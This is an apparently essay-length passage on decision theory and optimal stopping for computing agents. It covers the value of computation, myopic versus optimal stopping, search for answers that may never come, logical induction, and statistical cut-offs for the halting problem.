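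The example also shows that a rational agent can give up more utility by computing than the decision is worth. If the agent knew the second action's true rate, its expected utility would rise from 1/2 to 7/12, a gain of about 0.083. Seventeen simulations reduce its utility by more than that, yet the optimal policy goes beyond sixteen in about 15 runs out of 10,000. The agent cannot recover the utility it has already lost, and at every tie its prospects are exactly as good as they were at the start. It is therefore right to continue at every tie, though an observer might think it was caught in Clark's trap.

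"With probability one" here refers to the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the simulator's random number generator is faulty and strictly alternates between success and failure. An agent that is certain the generator works will never stop, even though it assigned this sequence probability zero. An agent that gave such a fault a small probability would grow more confident of it as the alternation continued, eventually conclude that it was learning nothing from the simulations, and stop.

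### A firm limit, and stopping too soon

In other problems, there is a number of computations that an optimal agent never exceeds. Suppose that the second action's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and that the first action's known rate is λ. Theorem 10 of Hay and colleagues limits an optimal agent to at most

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c} - 3$$

simulations. If λ is 1/2 and each simulation costs 0.001, this is 247. Theorem 5 gives an average of at most 125 for the same problem, because knowing the second action's rate would be worth 1/8.

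A tie means something different here than in Example 3. If successes and failures are equal after hundreds of simulations, the rate is probably close to 1/2. It then hardly matters which action the agent chooses, and one more simulation would barely change its estimate. In Example 3, the rate is either 1/3 or 2/3 however long the tie lasts, so the choice still matters just as much.

The limit follows from how much the agent would gain from one more simulation after it has done n. The gain is greatest when the agent's estimate for the second action is exactly λ, and it is then $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$. With the numbers above, this falls to 0.25/250 = 0.001 at n = 247, which equals the utility the agent loses by running a simulation. From then on, no single simulation adds more utility than it uses up, whatever the results have been. A longer series can't either, because each simulation in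 it adds, on average, no more than it uses up, so the agent should stop.

This limit leaves about 31,000 possible combinations of successes and failures, so a computer can find the optimal policy by working backwards from the longest runs. Hay and colleagues show that the time this takes grows with the square of 1/c.

A much simpler rule is to continue only when the next computation would be worth the resources it uses if no others followed. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy and prove that it never continues when the optimal policy would stop. However, it often stops too early.

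The same problem has an extreme case when λ, the known rate of the first action, is 1/2. The agent's initial estimate for the second action is also 1/2. One simulation is worth 1/12, so if each simulation deducts 0.001 from the agent's utility, the agent runs it. If the simulation succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3. A failure in the next one would return the estimate to 1/2, which is no lower than λ. No single result can then give the agent a reason to change its choice, so the next simulation has no value on its own. The myopic policy therefore stops after one simulation, however small the deduction is. The same happens if the first simulation fails.

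Two failures in a row would lower the estimate from 2/3 to 2/5, and then the agent should choose the first action instead. A plan to simulate once more, and then again only if that simulation fails, has an expected benefit of 1/60, or about 0.017. The computing it requires lowers expected utility by about 0.0013. The agent misses this plan because it looks only one step ahead, even though the expected benefit is more than ten times the expected loss.

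Callaway and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which an emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more might. They also tested a learned rule that combines the one-step value of a computation with the value of perfect information. In one task, an agent could take up to 29 samples before it predicted which of two outcomes would occur. Over the range of penalties per sample at which the optimal policy took more than one sample, the learned rule earned 20.3% more on average than the myopic rule, which looks only one step ahead. These were small artificial problems, and the results date from 2017, but in them the myopic rule stopped too soon, which is the opposite of the error Clark fears.

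### Is the price a second goal?

We have so far assumed c without explaining where it comes from. If designers add c as a penalty for computing to an agent built to prove theorems, the agent has two goals, proving theorems and saving steps, and it stops only when the second outweighs the first. Clark could then say that this supports him, since an agent with a single top goal still has no reason to stop.

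The objection is weaker because designers don't always have to add a penalty for computing by hand. In the intensive-care example, the program's utility function covers only what happens to the patient. Ventilating a patient in respiratory failure has high utility if done at once, but the utility falls with delay until treating her is no better than leaving her untreated. Horvitz and colleagues note that this decline could represent the rising risk of cardiac arrest. Suppose that each minute of delay adds one percentage point to the risk that a patient in failure will die, that the probability of failure is 0.5, and that survival has utility 1 and death 0. A minute of computing then lowers expected utility by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, even though the utility function doesn't mention computing.

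A penalty for computing time derived in this way changes with the circumstances. In Horvitz's example, the patient may begin to show critical signs of poor oxygenation. Delay then becomes more harmful, so the program should stop sooner, and a quick, rough method may be better than a slow, precise one. Only the facts about the patient have changed, not the utility function, though from outside this could look like a switch to a more modest goal.

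An agent can also have reason to stop computing because its time has other uses. Suppose that routine problems would give the theorem-proving agent one theorem every 50 days on average. By spending a day on a famous problem, it then gives up an average of 0.02 theorems, which economists call an opportunity cost. Because the agent cares only about theorems, it should leave the famous problem when another day on it, including whatever that day makes possible later, is worth less than 0.02 theorems.

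Hay and colleagues used the same idea in a program that played Go. The program's only aim was to win the game. It had an allowance of simulated games for each move and could save unused ones for later moves, so it had to weigh running a simulation now against having one more later. The researchers doubted that anyone could accurately estimate the value of a saved simulation, so they tried various fixed values and chose one that worked well. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64% of its games against a version that used UCT, then a standard method for choosing which moves to simulate. Some of the advantage came from choosing better simulations, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of stopping alone. But the researchers found that stopping early and saving simulations improved play substantially. Go programs have since become far stronger, but the experiment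 still shows an agent with one fixed aim that computes less on some moves because this helps it to win.

This reply works only if the agent could use its time or energy to serve its goal in some other way. An agent with a single question, no deadline and nothing else to do would lose nothing by continuing to compute, so Theorem 5 would not apply to it. Tuisov also distinguishes an agent that weighs the quality of its answer against the time and energy spent computing from one that may stop only when it can prove that its answer is the best. The second agent is much closer to the one in Clark's argument, because it isn't allowed to give up.

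### Putting the cost into the utility function

Halpern and Pass take a more direct approach. In their framework, the agent chooses a program, represented by a Turing machine M, and its utility depends on how the program runs as well as on what the program does. The expected utility of choosing M is

$$EU(M) = \sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\, t,\, M(s,t),\, C(M,s,t)\big).$$

Here s is the state of the world, t is the input, M(s,t) is the action the program outputs, and C(M,s,t) is its complexity. Complexity might mean running time, memory, or how hard the program is to find. The probabilities represent the agent's uncertainty, including uncertainty about its own programs and how long they will run.

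In one of their examples, a program is asked whether a number below $2^{40}$ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and answering "pass" is worth 1, but a program that takes more than $2^{20}$ (about a million) steps loses 10. A correct answer that comes too late is worth 0, less than a quick "pass". A sensible program tests the number for as long as the limit allows and passes if it has found no answer. The agent can give up without changing its goal, and it still prefers correct answers to passes, all else being equal.

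In this framework, unlike in the intensive-care example, an agent may dislike or enjoy computing for its own sake, or be indifferent to it. For one of their theorems, Halpern and Pass add the condition that the agent never prefers to compute more, which the framework itself doesn't require. So the objection is partly right about agents in this framework, because their designers may well have given them something extra to care about.

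An agent can have a permanent utility function and still stop computing if that function includes a term that penalizes computing. Clark claims that minds need goals that can change, but a utility function with this extra term does not have to change.

The two ways of setting the penalty for computing differ in practice. A penalty based on the other uses of the agent's time rises and falls with the value of those uses. If a designer instead writes a fixed penalty into the utility function, the agent will keep applying it after circumstances change. The agent would then give up on valuable problems if the penalty were too high, or work too long on poor ones if it were too low.

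A built-in penalty for computing can also make an agent behave much as if it were bored. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes someone who must guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. The person receives a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong, and incurs a small penalty for reading each one. The paper argues that after a fixed number of signals, the penalty for reading another outweighs its benefit, so the person ignores all later evidence. Two people with slightly different initial beliefs may stop at different points in the same series and reach opposite conclusions.

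The fixed number is correct for a reader who decides in advance how many signals to read, but a reader who decides after each signal is in the same position as the agent in Example 3. Whenever this reader has seen as many signals for 0 as for 1, the next signal is worth as much as the first, so if the first was worth reading, the next one is too.

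## How long should an agent search for an answer that may never come?

Suppose an agent runs a program that searches for something, such as a counterexample to a conjecture, and halts if it finds it. The agent believes the thing exists with probability p = 0.5. If it exists, each step finds it with probability h = 0.01, however many steps have already failed. If it doesn't, the program runs forever unless the agent stops it, which the agent can do at any time. Finding the answer is worth V = 1,000 units of utility, and each step reduces utility by c = 1.

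The program is deterministic, so these probabilities describe only the agent's ignorance. For now, we take p and h as given and set aside whether an agent could have sensible values for them.

### Working out when to stop

Until the program halts, the agent learns only that it hasn't halted yet. If an answer exists, n failures in a row have probability $(1-h)^n$. If none exists, they are certain. So by Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that an answer exists after n failures is

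$$b_n = \frac{p(1-h)^n}{p(1-h)^n + (1-p)} = \frac{0.99^n}{0.99^n + 1}.$$

This is 27% after 100 failures and 12% after 200.

The next step finds the answer with probability $b_n h$, so the agent should continue while

$$b_n h V > c.$$

With the numbers above, the agent continues while its belief is above 10%. After 218 failures, its belief is 10.06%, so it runs one more step. After 219, its belief is 9.97%, so it stops.

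An agent that follows this rule finds the answer with probability $0.5 \times (1 - 0.99^{219})$, or about 44%. The agent always runs 219 steps if no answer exists, but only 89 on average if one does, because it usually finds the answer before the limit. The overall average is 154 steps, and the expected net gain is about 445 − 154 = 291.

The answer's value to the agent, V, stays at 1,000 throughout the search and after the agent gives up. The expected benefit of a step would fall from 5 at the first step to 0.997 at the 220th only because the agent becomes less confident that an answer will come.

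An agent that misses the best search length by a factor of about two still gets around four fifths of the possible gain. The expected net gain is 235 for a plan to search for at most 100 steps and 242 for a plan to search for at most 400.

### A limit for any distribution of finishing times

The constant h is probably the least realistic part of the example. But even an agent with no idea when an answer would arrive can work out a limit on how long to search. Suppose it plans to run T steps unless it succeeds earlier. With probability 1 − p there is no answer and it pays for all T steps, so its expected cost is at least (1 − p)cT. Its expected benefit is at most pV, which it would get if it were sure to find any answer that exists. The plan can therefore be worthwhile only if

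$$T \le \frac{pV}{c(1-p)}.$$

With the numbers above, the limit is 1,000 steps, whether answers tend to come early or late. When h is 0.01 throughout, the longest plan that beats not searching is 899 steps.

This limit applies to the longest possible search, whereas Theorem 5 of Hay and colleagues limits the average number of computations. The limit is finite for any p below 1, so if each step reduces utility by the same amount, planning to search forever is never worthwhile unless the agent is certain that an answer exists. The limit grows quickly as p approaches 1, and is 99,000 steps at p = 0.99. If the agent can also receive other evidence during the search, the search length is no longer fixed in advance, and the limit then applies to the average number of steps when there is no answer.

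### Changing the numbers

For constant h, solving the stopping condition for n gives

$$n^* = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\cdot\dfrac{hV-c}{c}\right)}{-\ln(1-h)},$$

rounded up. If the prize is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the agent stops after 458 failures. Cutting the price of a step to 0.1 has the same effect, since only the ratio of V to c matters. (If the price falls after the agent has stopped, the same rule may tell it to resume.) A prize of 1,000,000 extends the search only to 917 failures, about four times the original length for a thousand times the prize, because each failure multiplies the odds that an answer exists by 0.99.

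An agent might also incur a penalty for giving up. In *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, Chew (1973) considers a searcher who looks for an object in several places, knows the object may be in a place nobody can search, and incurs a penalty for stopping without it. The unsearchable place corresponds to the possibility that no answer exists. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1968) points out that such a penalty is equivalent to adding the same amount to the prize. If our agent loses 500 by giving up, it therefore searches as if the prize were 1,500 and stops after 263 failures instead of 219.

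The chance of success often declines as a search goes on, because the agent tries the easy places first. Suppose that, if an answer exists, the chance of finding it at the next step is 1/(100 + n) after n failures, which starts at 0.01 and falls slowly. The agent's probability that an answer exists is then 99/(198 + n), and it stops after 170 failures. That probability is still 27% when it stops, but the answer, if there is one, is likely to be too far away. The prize also matters more than before. With a prize of 1,000,000, this agent would continue for 9,801 failures.

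Mathematicians face a similar problem when they look for integers x, y and z with $x^3 + y^3 + z^3 = k$. No solution exists if k leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9. *On a question of Mordell* (2020) reports that computers had by then found at least one solution for every other k up to 100. But according to *Sums of cubes and the Ratios Conjectures* (2021), mathematicians expect the solutions for a typical k to be at least exponentially sparse, if there are any. Each tenfold extension of the search range would then add at most about as many expected solutions as the last one, but take much more computing.

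New evidence can also raise the agent's belief that an answer exists. With the original numbers, suppose that after 200 failures the agent finds a lemma that is four times as likely to turn up if an answer exists as if none does. Its belief rises from 12% to 35%, and the stopping point moves from 219 failures to 357. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) proves a similar result for a searcher who keeps the best find so far and doesn't know which of two sources the finds come from. The searcher's standard for accepting a find never falls after evidence for the better source and never rises after evidence for the worse one.

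### When looking one step ahead is enough

The rule "continue while $b_n hV > c$" is based only on the next step. Hay and colleagues showed that such rules can make an agent stop too early, so using this one here needs a justification.

If $b_n h$ can only fall, then once a step's expected net gain, $b_n hV - c$, is zero or negative, it stays so for every later step. Planning to search for several more steps is then not worthwhile either, because none of them would gain anything on average. This argument applies whether $h$ is constant or declining.

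Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins introduced the general condition in 1961. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the agent should stop under the one-step rule, it should also stop under that rule at every later stage, whatever it observes. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that the one-step rule is then optimal when there is a last possible stage. It also proves this for problems with no last stage, under further conditions that hold when the payoff is a bounded prize minus a constant penalty per step.

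The one-step rule's simplest failure occurs when the chance of success starts low and rises. Suppose our agent must spend 20 steps writing the program before it can run it. The first step cannot find the answer, so an agent following the rule would not start. But the whole project has an expected net gain of 291 − 20 = 271.

Ross gives an example where even looking two steps ahead isn't enough. An object worth 100 is in one of two boxes, and each search of a box costs 50. The object is in the first box with probability 0.4 and in the second with probability 0.6. If the object is there, a search of the first box always finds it, but a search of the second finds it only 65% of the time.

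- One look at the first box has an expected benefit of 40, and one look at the second has 39. Neither is worth 50.
- The best plan with at most two looks loses 1 on average.
- A plan to look in the first box and then, if necessary, up to twice in the second gains about 2 on average.

The longer plan works because an empty first box proves that the object is in the second. In our main example, a failed search can only lower the agent's belief that an answer exists, because there may be no answer anywhere.

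Possible signs of progress cause the same difficulty. Suppose the agent has reached 219 failures and can run a check that costs 5. The check cannot find the answer, but it comes out positive with probability 0.4 if an answer exists and 0.1 if none does. The one-step rule gives the check no value. But a positive result would raise the agent's belief that an answer exists to 31%, making it worthwhile to search for up to 138 more steps. Given the probability of a positive result, the check is worth about 14, so the agent should run it.

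*A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) describes a fisherman who pays for time at a lake and must decide when to leave. Our main example is equivalent to a lake with at most one fish. Looking only a moment ahead is optimal if the price of time never falls and neither the expected number of fish left nor the expected value each remaining fish adds per unit of time ever rises. But if the fisherman is unsure how well stocked the lake is, a catch may raise his estimate of how many fish remain. Ferguson notes one such case where looking further ahead can improve on the simple rule. People testing software for bugs face the same kind of problem, and so might a mathematician whose first few lemmas suggest that there are more to find.

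### Searches that shrink without ending

In some models, a rational agent never stops searching, even though the prize is finite and searching takes time it could spend on something else. Hu and Zou (2024) give the search for a proof of a major conjecture as one application of their model in *Optimal Allocation Strategies in a Discrete-Time Exponential Bandit Problem*. In each period, the agent allocates its time between a safe activity and a risky search. If it must spend the whole period on one or the other, it searches until its belief that the search can succeed falls to a cutoff, and then stops. If it can divide its time as finely as it likes, it never stops, but the share it gives to the search shrinks towards zero.

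This happens because extra time within a period brings diminishing returns. The agent stops adding time while its belief, after a failure, would still be slightly above the cutoff. In the next period a little more searching is therefore worthwhile, and so on. The total time is nevertheless finite. For a cutoff belief $b^*$ and success rate λ, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-b^*}{b^*}\right).$$

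With p = 0.5, a cutoff of 10% and the same success rate as in our example, the agent does 218.6 steps' worth of searching in total, spread over all future time. Its chance of success is again 44%.

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) gives another reason why a search might never end. A researcher can examine many possible projects, of which at most one works, and starts with the cheapest. Each failure makes it less likely that any project works, but more likely that each remaining project is the right one. Benkert and Letina prove that if it is optimal to start, it is never optimal to stop before success. The search therefore has a positive probability of lasting forever, again at an intensity that falls towards zero. Total spending stays finite because the chance that any given project works never rises enough to justify the most expensive ones.

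Neither result contradicts the theorem that an optimal agent stops with probability one, because that theorem assumes that each computation reduces the agent's utility by at least some fixed amount. These searchers can make each period's effort as small as they like, whereas a computer can't run a fraction of a step. They also avoid Clark's trap, because they eventually put almost all their effort into other things.

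Other economists had suggested setting an "alarm clock" to end projects that go on too long. Benkert and Letina reply that an outsider may mistake a rational search for stubbornness, especially if it continues at a low level after many failures. A timer that ignores what the searcher has learned from its failures can end such a search too soon. This lesson is also relevant to boredom.

### Giving up on a search that would have succeeded

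On average, in 1,000 separate searches like our main example, the agent finds the answer in 445 and gives up on 555. In 500 of those 555, there was no answer to find. In the other 55, the agent would have found the answer if it had kept going. It can't tell which searches these are unless somebody else finds the answers.

A test that revealed whether an answer exists would prevent both kinds of waste. The agent would search only when an answer existed and would continue until it found it, for an expected net gain of 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450. Without the test it gets 291, so the test is worth 159 per search. About 110 of this comes from avoiding searches that cannot succeed, and about 50 from finding answers the agent would otherwise miss. Turing's theorem rules out a test that works for every program, so no agent can always avoid these losses.

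If the agent ran each of the 555 abandoned searches for up to 100 more steps, it would find about 35 of the 55 missed answers. These would be worth 35,000 in total, but the agent would lose about 53,500 on the extra steps. Giving up is therefore the right policy, even though an agent that uses it often enough is certain to miss some answers.

In 1953 Louis Mordell asked whether 3 is the sum of three integer cubes in any way other than 1³ + 1³ + 1³ and 4³ + 4³ + (−5)³, ignoring order. *On a question of Mordell* reported another solution 67 years later. Anyone who had searched for one in the meantime and given up had abandoned a search that could succeed. They may still have been right to give up, depending on what they knew, how much time and money the computing took, and how much they wanted the answer.

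People find it hard to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Knowing these figures, the students gave an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average, although the quality of the decision was the same.

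Baron and Hershey add that outcomes can still be useful evidence about probabilities in later decisions of the same kind. Our agent expects about one in ten of its abandoned searches to have had an answer. If others later found answers in 200 of the 555, it should conclude that its estimate of p was too pessimistic or its estimate of h too optimistic for such problems, and set a different stopping point for the next one.

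## Can an agent have sensible probabilities about undecidable questions?

The probability that an answer exists and the chance of finding it at each step determined where the search in the main example stopped. In 2000, Clark denied that anyone could meaningfully say how probable it is that Goldbach's conjecture has a proof, a counterexample or neither.

### Why standard probability theory seems to agree

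One law of probability is that if A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then in the logician's sense of "implies", every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the law must then be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit. By the same reasoning, it must give every mathematical truth probability 1 and every mathematical falsehood probability 0.

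For a search program, this means p must be 1 if the program would halt and 0 if it wouldn't, so the agent that started with p = 0.5 violated the law from the beginning.

The usual defence of these laws, from Bruno de Finetti and others, is that people who break them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that a bookmaker can do this to anyone who lacks a logical fact that the bookmaker has. If you are willing to buy or sell bets on the digit at 10%, you are certain to lose to someone who has computed it. Losing this way shows only that you have done less arithmetic, which isn't irrational.

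By 1950 I. J. Good had recognised the problem and proposed a weaker kind of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities to fit logic completely, which is the standard for an agent with unlimited time to think. Ian Hacking proposed another weaker standard in 1967. Under proposals like Good's and Hacking's, an agent needs to respect "A implies B" only once it has proved the implication, so it can give the digit a probability of 10% today and 0 or 1 after computing it. These proposals don't explain why today's number should be 10% and not 60%.

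### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a partial answer, called logical induction. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%.

1. A theorem prover runs in the background and adds proved statements to a list every day.
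2. On day n, the agent publishes a price $P_n(\varphi)$ for each statement φ, and must buy or sell shares at that price.
3. Traders respond to the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
4. To value a trader's holdings, consider every way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the prover has established so far. The trader exploits the market if its highest possible value grows without limit over time while its lowest possible value never falls below some fixed floor.

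A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. This relaxes de Finetti's standard, because the agent may lose money to someone who has computed more, but it can't lose without limit to a trader who takes bounded risks and uses an efficient strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates the traders, keeps each within a budget, and sets prices that their combined orders can't exploit.

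Many reasonable habits follow from this one condition. Every price must eventually settle, because if one kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If nobody can efficiently predict the far digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents while the prover is still working on it. At 60 cents, a trader could sell share after share and profit from about nine in ten, which is the explanation that the earlier proposals lacked.

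### What a logical inductor learns about halting

Three of the theorems are about halting. They apply to infinite lists of machines $m_1, m_2, \dots$ with inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, where a computer can efficiently write down the nth machine and its input. The machines themselves can run for any length of time.

- **Theorem 4.10.1.** If every $m_n$ halts on $x_n$, then $P_n(m_n \text{ halts on } x_n)$ tends to 1.
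- **Theorem 4.10.2.** If the axioms prove, for every n, that $m_n$ never halts on $x_n$, then $P_n(m_n \text{ halts on } x_n)$ tends to 0.
- **Theorem 4.10.3.** If no $m_n$ halts on $x_n$, whether or not the axioms prove it, and f is any computable function, then $P_n(m_n \text{ halts on } x_n \text{ within } f(n) \text{ steps})$ tends to 0.

Each theorem concerns the price on day n, which may be long before anyone could run the nth machine to the end. The theorems are significant because the same prices satisfy all three. An agent could satisfy the first alone by expecting every program to halt.

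An example shows why the third theorem holds. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the machine searching for a counterexample runs forever, and let f(n) be $10^n$. On day n, people can trade a share that pays $1 if the machine halts within $10^n$ steps. Suppose the price is at least 10 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can then sell one share, wait until the prover has shown that the machine didn't halt within $10^n$ steps, keep the money, and sell another share the next time the price is high enough. The trader never risks more than 90 cents at once, and the gains have no limit. A logical inductor's prices rule this out, so the price must eventually drop below 10 cents and stay there. The same argument works for any positive price.

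For some machines, the axioms neither prove nor refute "the machine halts" when there is no time limit. By Theorem 4.6.2 (non-dogmatism), the price of such a statement settles strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0 because a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. If the price sank to 0, the trader would end up with unlimited shares, and the prover would never rule out that each is worth $1. By Theorem 4.6.4, the final price is at least $C \cdot 2^{-\kappa}$, where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes the statement down and C is a fixed constant. Simple statements therefore have a higher minimum probability than complicated ones.

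In each of Clark's three cases, the inductor's probability for the conjecture converges. It tends to 1 if the conjecture has a proof, to 0 if it has a counterexample, and to a value in between if it is true but the axioms can't prove it. Reshetnikov's 215-state machine is a known example of the third case, assuming that ZFC is sound. If an inductor relies on ZFC, its probability that this machine runs forever will stay below 1, but its probability that the machine won't halt within $10^n$ steps, or any other computable number, will approach 1. The second probability is the useful one for deciding when to stop, because an agent that loses utility at every step gains nothing from an answer if waiting for it loses more utility than the answer is worth.

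Turing's construction is much less of a problem for an agent that answers with probabilities. For each n, we can write a program that computes the inductor's day-n price for the statement that the program itself halts. The program halts if the price is below 50 cents and loops otherwise. A similar program could make an agent wrong every time if the agent had to answer "halts" or "runs forever". By the paper's Theorem 4.11.2, which covers self-referential statements of this kind, the inductor's price tends to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by guessing which side of 50 cents the price will fall on.

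To calculate the value of more computation, an agent also needs probabilities that it doesn't expect to rise or fall on average as it thinks. If it can foresee that another hour of thought will raise its estimate, the estimate is too low now, and any calculation of what that hour is worth will be wrong. Hay and colleagues' model avoids this problem by assuming ideal probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor also avoids it in the long run, since the probability it gives a statement now approaches the probability it expects to give later.

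### Guarantees that hold only eventually

All these theorems are about what prices tend to, and none limits how long that takes. By Theorem 4.6.1, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you replace all its prices on day 23 with 0, or change its prices on any other finite number of days. So the definition alone implies nothing about the price of Goldbach's conjecture on the day an agent must decide whether to keep searching. The halting theorems are also about infinite sequences of questions, and an agent may have only one.

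Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on, and they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their account answers Clark if he meant that no computable method could give undecidable questions principled probabilities, but not if he meant that nobody can produce a trustworthy probability for Goldbach's conjecture by tomorrow.

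### Guessing from how long a program has run

Most people would bet that a program that has been running for a week won't stop in the next minute. Calude and Stay tried to make this intuition exact in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008). They choose an N-bit program uniformly at random, and a time from a computable probability distribution over running times. For any k, they can then compute a time T such that, if the program hasn't halted by T, the probability that it ever will is below $2^{-k}$.

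The proof adds up the probabilities that the assumed distribution gives to times after T. A suitable T always exists because any distribution over the whole numbers gives very little total probability to the numbers beyond some point. But T depends on the distribution, not on the program, and Calude and Stay call the choice of distribution "paramount". For one distribution they define, T needs to exceed k only by a constant that depends on the machine, so each extra step halves the bound. A hundred steps past that constant, the bound on the chance of halting is $2^{-100}$, even for a program that counts to a million and stops.

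They also have a result that doesn't depend on an assumed distribution. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, then "run this program and count the steps" describes t in only slightly more than N bits. So a short program that runs for a very long time can stop only at a time with a short description, and most large numbers don't have one. *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) proves this in a more general setting and shows that nobody can significantly improve the resulting cut-off time.

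However, the rarity of possible halting times doesn't make halting improbable. There are only $2^N$ programs of N bits, and each halts at most once, so almost all moments in a long enough stretch would have no program halting even if every program eventually halted.

The cut-offs are also far too long to use. Calude and Stay report a program of 3,484 bits that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Their cut-off for a program of N bits is more than $2^{2N}$ steps, which for this program is over $10^{2097}$. A program's length, and therefore its cut-off, also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole Goldbach search, which would make the cut-off absurdly short without changing the evidence.

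D'Abramo (2006) uses Bayes' theorem to reach a similar cut-off in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*. He adds a counter to a program, so that when it halts it prints the number of steps it took. He then assumes that the program does halt, that its complexity is k bits, and that each extra bit in the printed number makes that number about half as likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the number has more than k + 50 bits is around $2^{-50}$. So if the program halts, it almost certainly does so within about $2^{k+51}$ steps. For k = 50, that many steps would take about 80 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

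The argument depends mostly on the assumption about printed numbers, and D'Abramo gives a counterexample to it. A program that counts to $2^{n+1} - 2$ needs only enough bits to write down n, plus a fixed number c for the instructions. For n = 1,000, that is 10 + c bits, so D'Abramo's cut-off is $2^{61+c}$ steps. If c is 200, the cut-off is $2^{261}$, but the program runs for more than $2^{1001} - 2$ steps. D'Abramo replies that nobody needs probabilities for a program when its halting time is obvious from the code. This is fair, but a program that searches for a counterexample isn't a random string of bits either. Somebody wrote it for a purpose, so there is no particular reason why its running time should follow the pattern for random programs.

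### Sampling instead of assuming

A distribution of running times can also come from observation. In *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem* (2020), Calude and Dumitrescu describe a four-step method that samples real programs. In 2018 they had assumed the distribution was known, a choice they now concede can be "rather subjective and hard to substantiate".

1. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, a smaller margin λ for sampling error, and a probability δ that the sample is misleading.
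2. Collect N programs that halt, independently and at random, where
$$N = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\lambda^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right\rceil.$$
3. Let T be the time by which a share 1 − ε + λ of the sample has halted.
4. Run any new program for T steps. If it is still running, declare that it will never halt.

With ε = 0.005, λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm requires about 2.3 million programs, and T is the time by which 99.6% of them have halted. Calude and Dumitrescu prove that, with at least 99% confidence, no more than 0.5% of halting programs run for longer than T. They call the algorithm "anytime" because it can give an answer when interrupted and a more reliable one if it continues.

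The error rate applies only to programs that halt. An agent with a program still running at time T needs a different number, the probability that this program will halt later, and that also depends on how many programs halt in the first place. If a share p of all programs halt and a share ε of those take longer than T, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{halts later} \mid \text{still running at } T) = \frac{p\varepsilon}{p\varepsilon + 1 - p}.$$

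With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.5, this is about 1%. But the method provides only ε, and if p is 0.99, meaning that 99% of programs halt, the result is about 50%, so declaring that the program will never halt is no better than tossing a coin.

Lemus, Acuña and colleagues (2021), in *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity*, tried the method on a simple programming language. They sampled 13.8 million halting programs of at most nine symbols. They allowed each program up to 10,000 steps, but none took more than nine. A cut-off of nine steps therefore looks very safe for programs of this size. It fails for slightly longer ones, since some ten-symbol programs took 11 steps and some eleven-symbol programs took 13. A program that runs a Goldbach search would be longer still.

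### What no method can achieve

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2016) prove in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* that no method, even a randomized one, can make the error rate as small as we like for programs of every length if the programming language is about as concise as possible. This means that translating a program into it from another language adds at most a fixed number of bits. For every such language there is some positive share, the same for all algorithms, such that each algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on at least about that share of the programs of up to n bits, for infinitely many n.

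The proof uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt, which takes about n bits to describe. Anyone who had this number could run all the programs until that many had halted, list their outputs, and so find a string that no program of up to n bits produces. A much shorter description of the number would therefore give a program of under n bits that produces that string, which is a contradiction. If an algorithm failed on only one program in $2^d$, counting its "halts" answers would give the number to within roughly $2^{n-d}$, and correcting the remaining error would take only about n − d bits. For large d, the whole description would be too short, so d can't be large.

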